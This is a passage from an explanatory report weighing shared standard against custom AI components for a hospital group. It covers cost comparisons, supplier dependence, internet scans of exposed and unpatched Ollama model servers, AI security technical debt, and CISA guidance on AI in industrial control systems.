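| The same, but a flaw in the shared gateway does ten times the harm because all the hospitals fail together | 600,000/(200,000 − 150,000) | 12 |

Poor fit at one hospital can also change the result. Suppose adaptation would cost 200,000 there, so that hospital gets a custom gateway for 150,000 instead. The other five would pay 600,000 for validation and 250,000 for adaptation, bringing the total to 1 million, or 100,000 more than six custom reviews.

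The rows on expected losses are the least reliable, because nobody knows the chance of a serious flaw in a gateway that doesn't exist yet. A manager who already prefers one design can easily choose percentages that support it. It is more useful to find the percentages at which the decision would change and ask whether they are believable.

Sharing usually lowers the cost of upkeep. Suppose each year's changes cost 100,000 to retest centrally and another 10,000 to check at each hospital, while retesting each custom gateway costs 40,000. The six hospitals would together pay 160,000 a year if they shared and 240,000 if they used custom gateways. Over five years, sharing would save 400,000, even though the initial costs were equal. The saving would be larger if the example included the cost of writing six gateways.

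### Dependence on a supplier

The group's bargaining position weakens after it buys. On the original figures, ignoring upkeep, the group should refuse an extra charge of 20,000 a year before buying. Once the hospitals have paid for validation and adaptation, they can't recover that money, and leaving would cost each of them at least 150,000 for a custom review, or 30,000 a year over five years. The supplier could therefore raise its charge to almost 30,000 a year before leaving became cheaper.

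A contract can fix the price for several years or limit increases. The group can also make it cheaper to change suppliers by owning its adapters and test letters, exporting its settings in a format that other products can read, and keeping its tests of a second supplier's product up to date.

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers avoids a service provider's price rises but still depends on the model's developer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, examined 175,108 computers in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computers. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families, in that order, however the researchers weighted the count. Nearly half the computers used the same compression format, so one flaw in how models in that format process text could affect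 many of them. The owners chose their own hardware and settings, but most relied on the same few developers for new models.

### Scans of exposed model servers

SentinelLABS could examine these computers because anyone on the internet could reach them. Ollama's API has no built-in login. An ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but the standard instructions for the official container image open it to other computers, and many tutorials tell users to change the setting themselves. Without a firewall, a stranger may then be able to use the model, delete it or install another.

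Researchers have counted such servers in different ways. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, an index of devices on the internet, for signs of 15 programs used with AI models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, ran their own scans for Ollama. Every day for a year, they tried its default port on all public IPv4 addresses and asked each server that answered for its list of models and, from the tenth day, its software version.

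| Scan | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Up to 20 April 2025 | 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 computers running Ollama |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days between February 2025 and February 2026 | 152,137 addresses in total, 16,059 on the last day |

These totals don't measure how many servers were open at one time. On 25 April 2025, Xu and colleagues found 16,821 Ollama addresses, their highest daily count. Five days earlier, Hou and colleagues had reported about nine times as many, probably because the index they used still listed servers that had since disappeared, although the two methods may differ in other ways. Hou and colleagues' total of 320,102 also includes about 29,000 installations of Jupyter Notebook and FastAPI, general programming tools that many people use without a language model.

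Xu and colleagues also checked whether owners installed security fixes. For each of five known flaws, they rechecked on the last day the addresses that had reported a version without the fix. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server. The share of servers without the fix fell for some flaws, but mainly because new servers arrived with newer versions.

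The upgrade rates may understate how often owners upgraded, because Xu and colleagues divided by all the addresses that started with an old version, including those that vanished. Among addresses still visible at the end, the rate could have been as high as about 8%, which is still low. The scan also tracked addresses rather than owners, so a server would count as having disappeared if its owner replaced it with an updated one at a new address or put it behind a firewall.

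Other measurements have similar limits. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the computers advertised tool use, which shows that a model can produce requests for tools but not that anyone had connected it to a payment system or a database. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed one exposed Ollama server among routers and similar devices on the newer IPv6 network, which Xu and colleagues did not scan. It also warns that an open connection alone doesn't prove a language model is running behind it.

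These scans show that many self-managed servers stay open and unpatched, which supporters of standard designs might cite as evidence that organisations can't be trusted to run their own systems. But the scans miss servers that owners have hidden behind firewalls, so they can't show what share of self-managed systems is insecure. Many of the exposed servers may also belong to hobbyists, which would make them weak evidence of how hospitals run theirs.

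The servers are partly standard, because their owners used the same program and many probably copied the same installation instructions. A shared default can spread a mistake, but correcting the default can prevent that mistake on new installations. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers include a login or private-network controls in their instructions for remote access, and that hosting companies warn customers with open servers. Ten providers accounted for 47% of the observations, so warnings from a few companies could reach many owners.

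None of these four studies compared standard with custom deployments. A comparison would need similar organisations doing similar work, some using a validated design and some using a custom one. The same testers could then spend the same number of hours attacking each system, and record how soon they broke in and how long the owner took to repair the flaw.

### Security debt

Technical debt is the later work that a shortcut creates, such as rewriting hurried code before anyone can safely change it. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 papers on such shortcuts in AI, selected from 1,236 they screened. They sorted the problems into 31 types and linked these to 12 security concerns.

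Several of the 31 types are relevant to the choice between standard and custom designs. Glue code connects parts not designed to work together, and the review cites 18 papers that discuss it. Configuration debt builds up when settings become hard to manage or nobody records them properly. An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the developers' knowledge. For instance, if the hospital's billing office began reading the assistant's drafts to predict costs, an otherwise harmless change to the drafts' layout could cause billing errors.

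Both standard and custom designs carry technical debt. A group that buys six standard parts from six suppliers may need more glue code than one that writes a small system itself. But hospitals that write their own gateways may copy flawed code from one another, as the projects affected by ShadowMQ did.

Tukur and colleagues reviewed papers rather than working systems, so the eighteen papers they found on glue code show that researchers often discuss it, but not how many AI systems contain it or how often attackers exploit it. The review therefore can't establish which route creates more debt. It does give the group a reason to treat every adapter as ongoing work, with an owner who updates and tests it, rather than as a one-time installation.

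### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems are a hard test for standard designs because some actions, such as closing a valve, may have to happen in a fraction of a second. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 with partner agencies in the US and six other countries, gives voluntary advice on using AI with equipment that controls physical processes, for example at dams and water treatment works.

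CISA warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, especially if it helps control the process. Suppose a water company must close a valve within 100 milliseconds of a pressure surge to prevent a burst pipe. If a standard design sends every command through a gateway and a policy check that together take 300 milliseconds, the valve will close too late, even if each component passes its own tests.

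The same company could use a standard design for a slower task. In a fictional example from CISA, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days in advance, so a delay of a few seconds makes no difference. The water company could predict wear in its pumps this way and leave the valve to its existing controller.

Many plants use old devices that lack standard data formats and computing power. A 20-year-old pump controller, for example, may be unable to encrypt its readings or check a login. The company would then need a custom adapter, which attackers could use as a way in. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant's network. The adapter then only has to pass readings outwards, and the company can use standard encryption and logins on the computer that receives them.

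CISA also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Problems can grow before an operator notices them. Nobody can approve a valve command within 100 milliseconds, so human oversight at that speed has to happen beforehand. An engineer could set safe pressure limits, and the conventional controller could enforce them whatever the AI system recommends. For slower decisions, an operator could check the recommendation against a separate sensor before acting.

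Operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. CISA therefore recommends training them to check its output by other means, including their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong.

CISA wants owners to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poorly the AI system must perform before they do. The water company might return to a fixed maintenance schedule if the AI system missed two pump failures in a month. Its emergency plan should also explain how to disconnect the AI system while keeping the pumps running.

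CISA says owners can buy a system, build one or have a vendor customise one. It tells them to weigh the trade-offs but offers no method for comparing costs. Before choosing a novel AI system, owners should consider whether an established technology already meets the need. If they buy, they should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch off its AI features. A product that meets both conditions also reduces dependence on the supplier.

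A suitable standard may be hard to find. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary information technology and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. A custom design would still have to meet those safety standards.

### Deciding part by part

Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that general guidance often fits particular uses badly. They advise organisations to use it as a baseline and then identify where their own case needs more. An organisation can do the same with components by starting from standard ones and deciding separately for each part whether it needs a custom design.

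Standard software can enforce locally written rules. The hospital group could buy a standard gateway that blocks unauthorised requests, while each hospital decides which fields of a record an outside practice may see. In many parts of the system that need local design, only the rules need to be local.

| Part | Usual choice | Reason | Evidence for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Standard | Mistakes are hard to notice, and specialists have already tested widely used modules | A test showing that the equipment can't run a validated module, and a specialist's review of the alternative |
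| Identity and login | Standard | Administrators can close a person's access in one place | A test showing that the equipment can't use the login service, even through a gateway in front of it |
| File loading | Standard | A weight-only format can't run hidden commands | No such version of the model exists, and converting the file on an isolated computer doesn't work |
| Permissions | Local | They depend on what each person and program has to do | Several sites have the same jobs and pass the same tests with unauthorised requests |
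| Data access | Local | It depends on the contents of the records and the law that applies | The sites hold the same kinds of data under the same legal duties |
| Escalation to people | Local | It depends on who is on duty and how quickly harm could occur | Drills show that one arrangement works at every site |

For other parts, such as the model, the software that runs it and the gateways, the organisation could follow these steps:

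1. Write down what the part must do, including any time limit, the equipment it must work with and the laws on its data.
2. Test the closest standard part against those requirements, with the settings the site would use.
3. If it fails, find out whether a small adapter or a control outside the part would solve the problem.
4. Compare the cost of that solution with the cost of a custom part over its whole life, including upkeep, the cost of leaving the supplier and expected losses.
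5. Test the complete system, whichever part wins.

To justify a custom part, a team should show which written requirement the standard part failed, and that the custom part meets it without losing the standard part's protections. The team's belief that it could write something better is not enough. Someone outside the team should test the custom part. The organisation should then record it like any other deviation and make sure its owner has the time and money to maintain it. It should also keep the reasons for using the part in writing, much as ETSI requires for a poorly documented component.

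Under this procedure, the hospital group would use standard encryption, logins and file formats everywhere. A shared record gateway would initially cost the same as a custom one, but its lower upkeep costs would make it the better choice unless the supplier's charges cancelled out the saving. Each hospital would set its own rules for which fields the gateway releases and which specialist receives an urgent letter at night.

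One of the six hospitals still has old records software that can't limit access to a single patient's records. A custom gateway might solve the problem, but its review would cost 150,000 and the hospital plans to replace the software by the end of March 2027. Unless the replacement is delayed, the hospital would do better to keep its temporary copy of the records and join the shared gateway when the new software arrives.
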